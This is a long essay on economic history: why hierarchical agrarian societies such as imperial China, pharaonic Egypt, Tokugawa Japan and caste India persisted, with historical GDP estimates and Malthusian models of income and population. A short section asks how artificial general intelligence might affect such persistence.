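# Stagnant hierarchical societies: why some lasted for centuries, and whether stagnation could last under advanced AI

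## Which societies lasted, and what stayed the same in them

Until about two hundred years ago, almost everyone lived in a farming society where average income hardly changed from one century to the next, and where a small minority of kings, priests, officials, landlords or warriors lived on what the farmers grew. Some of these societies kept recognisably the same ranks for a very long time. Egypt had pharaohs for roughly three thousand years, and China had emperors for more than two thousand. Economists and historians have argued since the eighteenth century about why these hierarchies lasted. The argument now also bears on advanced artificial intelligence, which some people who study it suspect could keep a social arrangement in place for as long or longer.

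In a "stagnant" society, any of four things may persist: income per head, technology, the social order or the regime. Economic stagnation means that income per head shows no lasting rise over centuries, though it may swing a good deal from decade to decade, and total output may grow enormously if the population grows too. Technology can improve during economic stagnation, because farmers can adopt better seed and tools for centuries and end up no richer. The social order is the arrangement of ranks, land rights and taxation. It can easily outlive a regime, meaning a particular dynasty, government or state. A hierarchical society is one in which a ruling minority holds inherited or office-based rights to what other people produce, and such a society can in principle grow rich.

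In China, the form of government outlasted several dynasties. Invaders from Manchuria took the north from the Song dynasty in 1127, and the Mongols had conquered the rest by 1279. Rebels expelled the Mongols in 1368 and founded the Ming dynasty, which fell in 1644 to another rebellion and then to the Manchus, who ruled as the Qing until 1912. These changes of power were violent, and the population fell before both the Ming and the Qing took over. Yet each time, an emperor again governed through officials who taxed peasants and had studied much the same classical texts. *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2017) estimates that average grain yields rose by nearly half, from 220 jin per mu in 1402 to 326 in 1850 (a jin is about half a kilogram, a mu a fifteenth of a hectare). Income per head, however, was lower in 1850 than in 1402.

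### Five long-lived orders

Pharaonic Egypt lasted from the union of the Nile valley and delta under one king, around 3100 BC, to the Roman annexation of 30 BC. Historians divide its rulers before Alexander the Great into some thirty dynasties. Below the king were a vizier, literate officials, priests and soldiers. Below them were craftsmen and the peasants who made up most of the population, whose harvest the officials assessed and taxed. Central rule broke down three times, for a century or more each time, and Nubians, Persians and Macedonians later took the throne, usually adopting the pharaoh's titles. Horses, chariots and the shaduf, a counterweighted pole for lifting water, arrived in the second millennium BC, and the temples came to own a great deal of land. The persistence of the hierarchy is known from inscriptions and papyri. There is no income series for Egypt, so the stagnation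 of income is inferred from how little farming changed.

Imperial China lasted from 221 BC, when the king of Qin conquered his rivals, to the abdication of the last Qing emperor in 1912. Chinese writers ranked scholars first, then farmers, artisans and merchants, but the most important division was between officials and the people they taxed. Until about AD 900 a few hundred great families dominated the high posts, and from the Song dynasty onwards written examinations became the main route into office. The reach of the state also changed. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021) note in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* that the founders of the Ming registered every household by occupation and forced a sixth of the population to move onto land devastated during the Mongol period. They estimate that government services fell from 8.6 per cent of output in 1400 to 2.1 per cent in 1840.

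Tokugawa Japan lasted the shortest time of the five, and a single regime ruled it throughout. Tokugawa Ieyasu won supremacy in battle in 1600 and took the title of shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. His successors governed until 1868, while the emperor lived in Kyoto without power. About 260 lords held domains under them. The long peace turned the samurai, who were hereditary warriors, into salaried administrators. They made up perhaps 6 or 7 per cent of the people and ranked above farmers, artisans and merchants, with outcast groups at the bottom. *Regional Variation and the Asian Little Divergence* (Broadberry, Fukao and Guan, 2025) explains that the government rated land for tax by the rice it could yield, in units of about 150 kilograms. Under this fixed scheme, merchants grew rich, samurai fell into debt to them, and cottage industry spread through the villages. The Meiji government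 took over in 1868 and stripped the samurai of their privileges within a decade.

The Indian caste order has no founding date, but a late hymn of the Rigveda, from around 1000 BC, names four estates: Brahmins (priests), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (herders, farmers and traders) and Shudras (servants and labourers). Outside the four were groups whom the others treated as untouchable. The jati, a birth group with customary occupations whose members married one another, mattered more in daily life. There are thousands of jatis. Hindu kings, Muslim sultans, Mughal emperors and British governors all ruled over this order without having created it. Particular castes rose and fell in standing, and historians disagree about how rigid the ranking was before British officials began to list castes in their censuses. The constitution of 1950 abolished untouchability, but caste still influences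 whom most Indians marry.

In manorial England, by contrast, the order dissolved. When William I surveyed his kingdom in 1086, lords held most of the land in estates called manors. A villein, or unfree tenant, owed the lord days of work, could not leave without permission and paid a fee when a daughter married. Villeins ranked below free tenants and above slaves, who made up about a tenth of the people in the survey. Slavery died out in the following century. The Black Death of 1348–49 made labour scarce, and lords and Parliament tried and failed to keep wages and services at their earlier levels. Over the next century and a half villeinage gave way to money rents, though no statute ever abolished it. The king and the great landlords remained at the top. Broadberry and colleagues estimated in 2017 that income per head rose by 40 per cent between 1348 and 1400.

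Most of these social orders are famous because they lasted, so the list can't show how likely a hierarchy is to survive. Estimating that requires counts of states that include the many that fell early. The list is better evidence on whether a social order can outlast the regime that governs it. In Egypt and China, the order lasted through many regimes. India's order also lasted, and it never depended on any single regime. In Japan, the order and the regime ended together.

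### Measuring income before there were statistics

Nobody calculated national income in the eleventh century, so economic historians reconstruct it from tax registers, land surveys, price quotations and other records left by officials and scholars. This method is called historical national accounting. Historians use it to estimate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, then divide by population to get average income.

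Historians have unusually rich sources for China. Each dynasty compiled records to teach later ones how to govern, private scholars made their own enquiries, and local gazetteers described the economies of single counties and provinces. The official figures can mislead. The first Ming emperor ordered a count of land and people to learn how much tax he could raise, then fixed the revenue, after which the registers stopped reflecting real changes. Historians have used the other sources to correct for this.

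Farm output, about two-thirds of the total, comes from multiplication. Take the decade 1700–1710, for which Broadberry, Guan and Li (2026), in *Economic trends in Qing China*, set out the sum:

- 886 million mu of cultivated land, with 71 per cent of it under grain, at 272 jin per mu, gives 171 billion jin of grain.
- Divided among 138 million people, that is 1,240 jin a head, or about 620 kilograms a year.

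In 1840–1850, farmland covered 1,265 million mu, with 66 per cent of it under grain and a yield of 321 jin per mu. That gives a harvest of 268 billion jin, more than 50 per cent larger than the earlier one. But the population had reached 412 million, so grain per person had fallen to 650 jin.

The researchers estimate industry and services in a similar way, but from thinner evidence. They use output figures for iron, copper and salt. They estimate commerce from the volume of goods that had to reach a market, and government from the number and pay of soldiers and civil servants. They turn each series into an index and add the indices together, weighting each by its share of the economy in 1840. To convert the result into money, they compared the prices of seven goods, from rice to bar iron, in China and Britain in 1840. On that comparison, Chinese income per head was just under 24 per cent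 of the British level, or $599 in 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries and periods. The economist Angus Maddison put the bare minimum for a whole society at $400 a year, which is the World Bank's old poverty line of a dollar a day plus a little for the rich elite that every society has.

The Japanese accounts also start from land and harvests, then estimate industry and services from how many people lived in towns and how densely the countryside was settled. India lacks long series on harvests, so researchers estimate farm output from what people could afford to eat. They divide the daily wage by the price of grain and assume that when this grain wage rises by 10 per cent, each person eats 4 per cent more. They then multiply consumption per person by population and add exports.

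Broadberry and colleagues judge their estimates of Chinese income per head to be accurate within 5 to 15 per cent for the Song and Ming, and within 5 per cent for the Qing, and they suggest about 80 per cent confidence in those ranges. Some of the flatness comes from the method. For lack of better evidence, the estimates assume that textiles, building, housing and domestic service, together about an eighth of the economy, grew in step or nearly in step with population, so a real improvement in how people dressed would barely show. The regional figures are another reason for caution. In 1850 the estimate for northern China is $353 a head, which is below the supposed minimum for survival, while the estimate for the Yangzi Delta around Shanghai is $1,003.

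A single bad assumption can badly distort an estimate of how rich a society was. One estimate made Mysore, in southern India, as rich as Britain in 1800–01 because it assumed 24 industrial proprietors for every industrial worker. Broadberry and colleagues report that a later historian used a more believable class structure and got $924, about half the level of northwestern Europe.

### Chinese incomes from 980 to 1850, with Japan and India beside them

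The Chinese column below is the revised index from Broadberry et al. (2021), converted to dollars at the 1840 level. The Japanese figures are from the comparison in Broadberry et al. (2025), and the Indian figures are from Broadberry et al. (2017).

| Year | China | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 (Song) | 828 | | |
| 1020 (Song) | 1,016 | | |
| 1120 (Song) | 731 | | |
| 1400 (Ming) | 765 | | |
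| 1600 (Ming) | 792 | 667 | 682 |
| 1700 (Qing) | 1,030 | 675 (in 1721) | 622 |
| 1750 (Qing) | 726 | | 573 |
| 1800 (Qing) | 649 | 828 (in 1804) | 569 |
| 1850 (Qing) | 599 | 903 (in 1846) | 556 |

*GDP per head in 1990 international dollars*

Chinese income per head in 1620, near the end of the Ming, was within 2 per cent of its level in 980. It had risen and fallen several times between those dates, and the gains of the early Song were gone by 1100. Income was high in 1700, after the wars and famines of the Manchu conquest had left more land for each survivor, but it fell by about 40 per cent by 1840. Total output was eight times as large in 1840 as in 980, but the population was eleven times as large, so the economy had grown without making ordinary families richer.

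The series has two long gaps, from 1120 to 1400 and from 1620 to 1690. The researchers used only years when each dynasty's territory was stable, so the table covers China's settled periods and omits the collapses between them.

India's income per head fell by nearly a fifth between 1600 and 1850, from a peak under the Mughal emperor Akbar. Japan had been poorer than China through the Middle Ages, at under $600 a head, but *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2019) found that its income per head was trending upward well before the reforms of 1868. It rose by 35 per cent between 1600 and 1846, or roughly an eighth of one per cent a year. Someone who lived to sixty would have seen a rise of about 7 per cent and might well not have noticed it. Because the growth lasted, Tokugawa Japan was not stagnant by the definition given earlier, despite its rigid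 ranks.

The Chinese figures have drawn heavy criticism. In *China's GDP*, Solar noticed that the first published version implied an absurdly large Ming government, and calculated that correcting this would lower income per head by up to a third, mainly in the Ming period. Broadberry, Guan and Li rechecked their sources, found that they had counted the upkeep of the palace and the imperial family as government services, and lowered the Ming figures by 14 per cent on average. In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Solar was still dissatisfied, especially with the population series.

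In 2025 the economist Thomas Rawski challenged the claim that income fell under the Qing. New research by the historian Cao Shuji puts the population of 1680 at 185 million, far above earlier estimates, and Rawski argued that the margin of error for population around 1700 should grow from 5 per cent to about 34. With margins that wide, income might have fallen, held steady or risen. Broadberry and colleagues reply that Rawski pairs the highest possible population with the smallest possible area of farmland, although the two rise and fall together. Their economic reasoning seems right, but their statistical support for it, a correlation of 0.98 between land and population, is weaker than it looks. The land series joins six observations with smooth curves, and any two series that climb steadily will correlate closely.

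Other evidence mostly points to decline. In the big cities, an unskilled man's wage bought 1.7 times a family's basic needs in 1738 but only 1.0 times by 1850. Life expectancy fell by three to thirteen years in four of five studies of family registers and villages. In the fifth, which covers the Qing nobility, life expectancy at birth rose from 22 to 32. These samples are too small to be strong evidence, but they are consistent with what Broadberry and colleagues suggest, that officials and merchants may have written of the eighteenth century as prosperous because it was prosperous for them.

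The disagreement hardly matters for the narrower question of stagnation. Even at the most favourable end of Rawski's margins, grain per head rises from 764 jin to 777 over about 140 years, or less than 2 per cent.

### Is "unchanging" a stereotype?

Much of the talk about timeless societies came from people writing from far away. Hegel, lecturing in Berlin in the 1820s, placed China outside the movement of history. Marx based his idea of an unchanging Asia partly on reports by colonial officials and travellers such as François Bernier, a French physician at the Mughal court. Perdue, in *China in the Early Modern World*, thinks historians have to explain why myths remain so compelling as well as correct them. The same habit affected income estimates. In his estimates of the 1990s, Maddison had Chinese income per head rising from $450 to $600 under the Song, and he assumed that it then stayed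 at $600 until the middle of the nineteenth century.

The sociologist Jack Goldstone made the best-known case against the stereotype. Goldstone (2002) argued in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* that many premodern economies went through efflorescences, temporary upswings in which population, living standards, towns and technology all advanced together. His examples include medieval Europe, Holland in its Golden Age and Qing China. On this view, growth itself long predated 1800, and the new elements were engines that ran on fossil fuel, the use of experimental science to solve production problems, and a large class of craftsmen and entrepreneurs who had learned some mechanics. Goldstone holds that this combination arose only in Britain and was unlikely to have arisen anywhere else.

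The Chinese accounts support part of this. Income per head rose by 23 per cent between 980 and 1020 while the population grew by a third, which counts as an efflorescence. Qing China is a weak example because, although its population grew rapidly, evidence on wages and grain suggests that most people were getting poorer.

Broadberry (2020), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, argues that Goldstone conflates two patterns that can follow an efflorescence. In one, the economy shrinks and the gains disappear. In the other, income levels off and the next spell of growth starts from that level. Goldstone had written that an efflorescence usually worked like a ratchet, which is the second pattern. Broadberry replies that most of world history would then show a rising trend, and it doesn't. A calculation for China supports Broadberry. Chinese income per head was $599 in 1840. It would have been about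 $2,300, close to the British figure of $2,521, if China had kept its early Song gain and added another of the same size every two centuries.

Italy followed the first pattern, with $1,482 a head in 1300 and $1,244 in 1800. England followed the second, with $755 in 1300, $1,090 in 1400 and $1,114 in 1500, and Great Britain had $1,563 by 1700. In *Dating the Great Divergence*, Goldstone (2021) looks at the same kind of record for northwestern Europe and stresses that growth came in a few short bursts with long flat stretches between them. Broadberry does not really deny the flat stretches, but the two differ over whether a plateau counts as failure. Broadberry's distinction is more useful for studying persistence. Most old societies could grow for a few decades but could not keep the gains, so an explanation of stagnation has to account for the losses as well as the shortage of new ideas.

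A narrower but more defensible claim than the stereotype survives Goldstone's objection. China changed its crops, its way of choosing officials, the size of its state and, several times, its rulers. Yet income per head stayed between about $600 and about $1,030 over the years the accounts cover, from 980 to 1840. Rulers in China and Japan also worked to maintain continuity, so the persistence of rank was not an invention of foreign visitors. Chinese officials compiled their histories so that the next dynasty could govern as the better ones had, and the Tokugawa shoguns made laws to keep samurai and farmers in their places.

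### The question that AGI raises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, including growing food, collecting taxes, guarding a palace and inventing a better plough. In each of the five societies, humans did all of this work, so the rulers depended on a great many people, and new techniques arrived only as fast as people invented them and passed them on. AGI would end both conditions. Which of the things that sustained the old societies would it remove, and which would it strengthen? The answer may well differ for hierarchy and stagnation, since Tokugawa Japan kept its ranks while incomes slowly rose.

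## How population growth kept incomes low

In Qing China the population tripled, growing faster than the harvest, so each person had less grain. The standard explanation of this pattern goes back to the English clergyman Thomas Malthus and his 1798 book *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. In a passage reprinted in *The Malthusian Trap*, an introduction on the website LessWrong, Malthus supposed that the number of people grows before the supply of food does, so food that once supported seven million people has to feed seven and a half or eight million. There are then more labourers than the work requires, and the poor live worse. Two kinds of check stop the growth. Preventive checks, such as late marriage and contraception, lower the number of births, while positive checks, such as disease, war and extreme poverty, raise the number of deaths.

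### The model

Economists have since turned Malthus's argument into a simple mathematical model with two assumptions: land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and people who are better off have more surviving children.

Output Y depends on land Z, labour L and productivity A, which measures how much a given amount of land and labour can produce:

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

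The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much output depends on land. If employers compete for workers, the wage W equals what one more worker adds to output:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

With α at 0.5, four times as many workers on the same land earn half as much each.

The second assumption makes the population respond to the wage. At some wage W*, births equal deaths. Above W* the population grows, which pushes the wage down, and below W* it shrinks, which pushes the wage up. The population can hold steady only when W equals W*, and solving the wage equation for L at that point gives the equilibrium population:

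L* = Z × [(1 − α)A / W*]^(1/α)

So L* is proportional to A^(1/α), while the wage ends up at W* whatever the value of A. Take a country of one million people who earn a wage of 100, with α at 0.5, and suppose that better ploughs and seed double productivity. The wage immediately doubles to 200, then falls to 141 when the population reaches two million and back to 100 when it reaches four million. The country now produces four times as much, but its workers earn the same wage as before. Landowners receive a constant share α of output as rent, so total rent has also quadrupled.

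The wage W* is called subsistence, which is misleading because it need not be close to hunger. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *The Determinants of Income in a Malthusian Equilibrium* (2023), wrote that preindustrial societies were "not typically starvation economies". W* depends on everything that affects births and deaths at a given income, including hygiene, violence and the age at which people marry. If a disease kills more people at every level of income, the survivors need a higher income before births can keep up with deaths, so a dirtier society ends up with higher incomes than a cleaner one. The paper also finds that productivity in industry raises long-run income but productivity in farming does not, probably because cheaper cloth makes people better off without feeding more children.

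Qing China provides a rough check on the arithmetic. If α is 0.5 and land and technique do not change, tripling the population should cut income per head by a little over 40 per cent. Estimated income per head in China fell by about that much between 1700 and 1840. The match is partly luck, because farmland grew by 43 per cent over the period and yields by 18 per cent, and historians dispute the population figure for 1700.

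### How long the adjustment takes

A society might take a very long time to reach the equilibrium. The speed depends on how strongly population growth responds to income. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that in preindustrial England, a doubling of income raised ten-year population growth by 3 to 6 percentage points.

The half-life, which is the time the population needs to close half the gap to its equilibrium, follows in a few steps. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so 6 points per doubling means a response γ of 0.06/0.69, or 0.087, per unit of log income. When the population is 1 per cent below its equilibrium, the wage is α per cent above subsistence, and growth per decade is αγ per cent faster than it would otherwise be. With α at 0.5, the population closes 0.5 × 0.087, or about 4.3 per cent, of the remaining gap each decade. The half-life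 in decades is then

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − αγ)

which comes to 15.7 decades, or roughly 160 years. At 3 points per doubling the population closes only 2.2 per cent of the gap each decade, and the half-life is about 320 years.

If a plague kills a third of the people, the wage jumps by 22 per cent. Even with the faster of the two responses, after 160 years the population is still 18 per cent below its old level and the wage is 11 per cent above subsistence. About six generations would have lived noticeably better than their ancestors, even though the society fits the Malthusian model perfectly.

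### Comparing countries from the year 1 to 1500

If the model is right, places with better land or techniques should have had more people, but not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. In their version of the model, subsistence income depends on the cost of raising children. Parents spend a fixed share of their income on children, and the population holds steady when that share pays for exactly one surviving child per adult. They also apply productivity to land alone, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the farmland. The population eventually doubles, whereas in the version above it quadruples. Both versions make the same prediction about income.

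Dense populations may themselves produce more inventions, so a direct comparison of technology with population density would be weak evidence that technology raised density. Ashraf and Galor therefore used the number of years since most people in a country took up farming as a stand-in for technology. Countries that started early had more advanced writing, metalwork and transport in the years 1 and 1000. Some hidden factor might still have caused both early farming and later crowding, so they added instruments, which are variables that influence the outcome only through the cause under study. Their instruments were the numbers of wild plant and animal species in each region that prehistoric people could have domesticated. Regions with more of these species began farming sooner, and the method assumes that the species affected population density thousands of years later in no other way.

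The table gives the percentage change that goes with a 1 per cent longer history of farming, after allowing for land quality, latitude, access to water and continent.

| Year | Density, all countries | Density, with instruments | Density, countries with income data | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 3.46 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| 1000 | 1.48 | 2.93 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 1500 | 1.09 | 2.08 | 1.34 | 0.16 |

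The same was true of land quality. In 1500, land that was 1 per cent more productive supported 0.58 per cent more people, whose incomes were 0.04 per cent higher. None of the effects on income is statistically significant.

The income results rest on only 26 to 31 countries, depending on the year, which was too few to use the instruments. Failing to find an effect in so small a sample is weak evidence that there was none. The margin of error for 1500 includes an effect as large as about 0.4, which would make a country with twice as long a history of farming about a third richer. That country would also have been about two and a half times as densely populated, so most of the gain would still have gone into a larger population.

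Migration could produce the same pattern without any Malthusian change in births or deaths. If workers moved freely to wherever wages were highest, productive regions would fill up until wages were equal everywhere. But progress in one region would then raise wages in all of them. Ashraf and Galor compared technological change between 1000 BC and the year 1 with changes in population density and income over the following thousand years. Density rose more where technology had advanced more, but income did not. There was also no general rise in income, which counts against the migration explanation.

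That would be a good argument if the population figures were reliable. They come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, and Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that most of its estimates for years before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones admitted that they had no evidence for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but still published two thousand years of figures for it. They often inferred a place's population from their view of its economy, so a study that finds dense populations in advanced economies may partly reflect their assumptions. Guinnane also notes that they used the same growth figure for 35 per cent of countries between the years 1 and 1000, the period Ashraf and Galor relied on to rule out migration.

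The income figures come from Angus Maddison and carry a similar risk, since he assumed that Chinese income stayed flat for centuries. Ashraf and Galor knew this and repeated their analysis with less weight on countries that shared an identical income figure. The effects on income stayed small. This helps a little, but the reweighted analysis still uses guessed incomes. Their results match Malthus's theory, but it would be unwise to rely on them heavily.

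### England and the Black Death

England has far better records. Clark compiled wages for unskilled building workers back to the thirteenth century, parish registers give the population from about 1540, and manorial records show its trend before that. Bouscasse and colleagues used them to measure productivity from 1250 to 1870. In logarithms, the wage equation becomes

w = constant + a − αl

where lower-case letters stand for the logarithms of wage, productivity and labour. Given α, anything in the wage that population cannot account for must be productivity.

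To find α they needed an event that changed the population without changing farming methods. The Black Death of 1348 comes close. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and left out the 1350s because in 1351 Parliament capped wages at their pre-plague level. Wages rose by 0.70 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in population. They estimate that the plague killed about 32 per cent of the English, which at that slope would raise wages by about 31 per cent. Their fuller model, which includes capital such as barns and ploughs, gives land an exponent of 0.54 and yields the same slope.

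Plague kept returning, and by 1450 the population had fallen to half its level in 1300. Then the population recovered, and wages fell again. By 1630 England had almost exactly the same population and wage as in 1300, so its workers were no more productive than they had been then. The estimate of productivity growth before 1600 is therefore zero, with a range from minus 1 to plus 1 per cent a decade, which allows for slow progress. Michael Kremer's figures for world population imply productivity growth of about 0.4 per cent a decade between 1200 and 1500. At that rate, English productivity would have risen by about 15 per cent in 350 years, too little to detect now.

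The pattern changed after 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew by 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The starting date is less certain than the change itself. Their simplest calculation gives a 59 per cent chance that growth began before 1640, though the fuller versions all give 1600 as the most likely date.

Growth of 2 per cent a decade raises productivity by nearly half over two centuries, yet builders' wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800. Friedrich Engels, who observed the factory towns of the 1840s, thought that capitalists were keeping the gains. The Malthusian explanation is that wages stayed low because the number of workers was growing much faster than the amount of land. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to nearly 20 million in 1860, and a simulation using the population's estimated response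 to income reproduces most of that increase.

### How strong was the pull?

Bouscasse and colleagues give two half-lives for England before the Industrial Revolution, 356 years and 115 years. The estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how many days a year people worked. After the Black Death, labourers seem to have taken much of their gains as time off. Between 1270 and 1440 the real day wage rose by 161 per cent, but annual income rose by only 70 per cent. A researcher who assumes a constant working year finds an enormous rise in income followed by hardly any extra population growth, and concludes that population barely responded to income. Allowing for the shorter year makes the rise in income smaller and the estimated response stronger.

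The longer half-life also rests on an imprecise estimate of how population growth responded to income. The estimated response is 0.03 per unit of log income, or about 2 extra percentage points of growth per decade for a doubling of income. Its range is −0.06 to 0.12, so English population growth might not have responded to income at all. With a variable working year, the response is 0.09 and the range, 0.05 to 0.14, excludes zero. The 115-year figure therefore seems better, provided that the working year really did change so much. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *Clark’s Malthus delusion*, criticised Clark for assuming a constant year when estimating English farm output, but an older indirect estimate that Clark co-authored found only modest changes in days worked.

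Earlier studies of England between 1540 and 1870 disagreed just as much. Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson estimated a half-life of 107 years, while Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills estimated 431 years.

Deseau (2023), in *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*, used a different method, calculating the half-life from published estimates of how marriages, births and deaths respond to income. The median estimates imply that 10 per cent more income gives 2.1 per cent more surviving children through marriage and births, and 1 per cent more adults who survive to fifty. Adding the two responses and multiplying by an α of 0.5 implies that about 15 per cent of the gap between income and its long-run level closes in each 25-year generation, for a half-life of 112 years. Weaker and stronger responses from the same literature give half-lives of 64 to 230 years. The published version, Deseau (2024),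 covers nine European economies, with half-lives ranging from 20 years in Sweden to about 230 in England.

Madsen, Robertson and Ye (2019), in *Malthus was right*, disagree with nearly everyone else. Using data for up to 17 countries between 900 and 1870, they found a strong Malthusian pull almost everywhere. Their VoxEU summary, *Taking Malthus seriously*, gives half-lives of 11 to 12 years, but also convergence rates of 2 to 3 per cent a year, which would mean half-lives of 23 to 35 years. The figures probably differ because they come from separate regressions. Deseau lists the paper's half-lives as 11 years for wages, 12 for population and 29 for income.

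| Estimate | Place | Half-life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | Up to 17 countries | 11 to 29 |
| Deseau, published version | Sweden | 20 |
| Lee and Anderson | England | 107 |
| Deseau, working paper | England | 112 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, variable working year | England | 115 |
| Deseau, published version | England | about 230 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, constant working year | England | 356 |
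| Crafts and Mills | England | 431 |

It is hard to believe that births and deaths adjusted fast enough to produce the very short half-lives. A population that lost a third of its people to plague would have to grow by about 1.9 per cent a year to make up half the loss in 12 years. Even during its population explosion between 1740 and 1860, England grew by only about 1 per cent a year. Errors in old data can also make recoveries look too quick, because if a mistake makes one decade look rich, incomes will seem to fall back in the next. Deseau points out that Madsen and colleagues filled gaps in their series by interpolating from different kinds of sources. A half-life of one to two centuries fits the English evidence better, though the Swedish evidence is a reason not to apply it everywhere.

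### Centuries above subsistence

If the pull toward subsistence was so weak that a society could stay well above it for several hundred years, it is unclear in what sense that society was trapped. In *The Malthus delusion*, Persson (2008) accused Clark of dismissing Maddison's income estimates because they did not fit Malthusian logic. Guthmann goes further in *The Malthusian Trap Never Existed*, arguing that Europe went through long periods of development and decline from ancient Greece to the nineteenth century, with no subsistence level for incomes to hover around.

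Guthmann's evidence is mostly the share of people who lived in towns, which rises and falls with national income in countries with good accounts. Ashraf and Galor warn against using this share to measure income, because in a Malthusian world better technology makes societies denser and more urban without necessarily making their people richer. But the objection that no single subsistence income fits every society does not depend on data about towns. Italian income per head in 1300 was two and a half times the Chinese level of 1840.

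The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Guthmann, accepts that incomes varied a great deal. DeLong (2023), in *Hoisted from the Archives*, contends that such variety is how Malthusian dynamics look in practice. The model of Bouscasse and colleagues makes the point precise. Suppose productivity grows at a steady rate of μ per decade. To cancel it out, population must grow by μ/α per decade, and people will have that many children only if their wage is high enough. The wage therefore settles above its zero-growth level by

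μ / (αγ)

in logarithms. With the estimates for a variable working year, productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade doubles the wage in the long run, and 6 per cent quadruples it. When growth stops, the wage slides back, but the slide takes centuries. Efflorescences like those of Song China and Golden Age Holland are therefore compatible with the model.

In a Malthusian economy, steady productivity growth eventually leaves income settled at a higher level, whereas in a modern economy it keeps making people richer. By the same formula, the growth of 0.4 per cent a decade suggested for the Middle Ages would have left the wage only about a tenth above its level with no growth. England's 2 per cent a decade after 1600 would have raised it by a little under 60 per cent, had nothing else changed.

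The reply weakens the simplest version of the Malthusian story, in which population growth alone kept people poor. If population growth pulled incomes back down only weakly, slow technological progress has to explain more of the poverty. On this formula, productivity growth of 1 per cent a year, which is ordinary today, would have raised medieval wages more than ninefold before population growth caught up. Incomes stayed low because productivity gains were small and slow, and population growth eventually absorbed them.

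If recovery takes more than a century, the model is also hard to test against incomes, because almost any history of incomes is compatible with it. Records of marriages, births and deaths provide a better test. Deseau cites work on Swedish counties between 1816 and 1856 that compared places with good and bad harvests. It found that a 10 per cent higher income raised fertility by 1 per cent and marriage by 1.6 per cent, and lowered mortality by 0.9 per cent. In England between 1540 and 1850, couples married sooner and had children closer together when real wages were higher. French people between 1650 and 1820 also married younger when they were better off. These responses are small but in the direction Malthus predicted.

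Both of the model's assumptions eventually failed in England. Steam engines allowed coal, which needs very little land, to replace draught animals and firewood, which need pasture and forest. Coal's share of the energy supply in England and Wales rose from about a tenth (7 petajoules) in 1560 to more than nine-tenths (1,689 petajoules) in 1850. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the exponent on land fell from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. As land mattered less, extra workers depressed wages less, and the same rate of progress could support a far higher income. Late in the nineteenth century, richer people also began to have fewer children, reversing the earlier link between income and births.

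### What the model leaves unexplained

The equations apply whoever owns the land, and the rent could go to a pharaoh, a temple, a few hundred lords or the peasants themselves. If peasants own their fields, they keep the rent as well as the wage, and the population grows until the two together provide only subsistence. If a landlord or tax collector takes a share, the land supports fewer peasants, but in the long run they are no poorer. Malthus's argument can therefore explain why most people were poor in a society of equals as easily as in a steep hierarchy. It does not explain why one family would rule for centuries or why rank would pass from father to son.

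The wage equation also assumes free bargaining. The political scientist and economist James Robinson, discussing an earlier draft, asked whether a competitive labour market was an anachronism in medieval England (Robinson 2023, in *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"*). Many of the people were unfree villeins. Bouscasse and colleagues chose building workers partly because their work was relatively voluntary. They add that if employers had always underpaid by the same proportion, the estimates would not change, since a constant discount affects only the constant in the equation. A discount that shrank as villeinage faded would look like rising productivity, but they expect this error to be small because the change was slow. That is reasonable for estimating productivity, but they consider coercion only as a source of measurement error, although it was a large part of the social order for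 villeins.

The model also does not explain productivity, A, which it takes as given. It therefore does not explain why English productivity barely moved for three and a half centuries, even though millions of people worked the land every year and any of them would have gained, at least for a lifetime, from a better way of farming.

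## Why technology advanced so slowly

A Malthusian economy stays the same only if its technology does. If techniques improve faster and faster, population growth eventually cannot keep up. Malthus's argument therefore cannot explain centuries of stagnation without an account of why improvements were so rare.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A field that feeds one family cannot also feed another, but a better plough works for everyone who copies it, and designing it costs the same whether a thousand farmers use it or a million. Suppose each person has the same small chance of inventing something. A population twice as large then produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. If g is what one person adds to the yearly growth of productivity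 A, and L is now the whole population,

growth rate of A = g × L

In the Malthusian model, population is proportional to A^(1/α), where α is the exponent on land, so it grows 1/α times as fast as productivity:

growth rate of L = (g/α) × L

Under ordinary exponential growth the rate is constant. Here the rate doubles whenever the population does.

On Kremer's account, technology advanced slowly mainly because there were so few people to advance it. He estimated g/α from figures for world population between one million BC and 1990, and found that each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year. The world had about 170 million people in the year 1, which implies growth of 0.52 × 0.17, or 0.09 per cent a year, and a doubling time of nearly 800 years. By 1800 it had 900 million, which implies 0.47 per cent and a doubling time of about 150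 years. If α is a third, productivity in the year 1 was growing by 0.03 per cent a year, so someone who farmed for forty years would have seen it rise by little more than 1 per cent.

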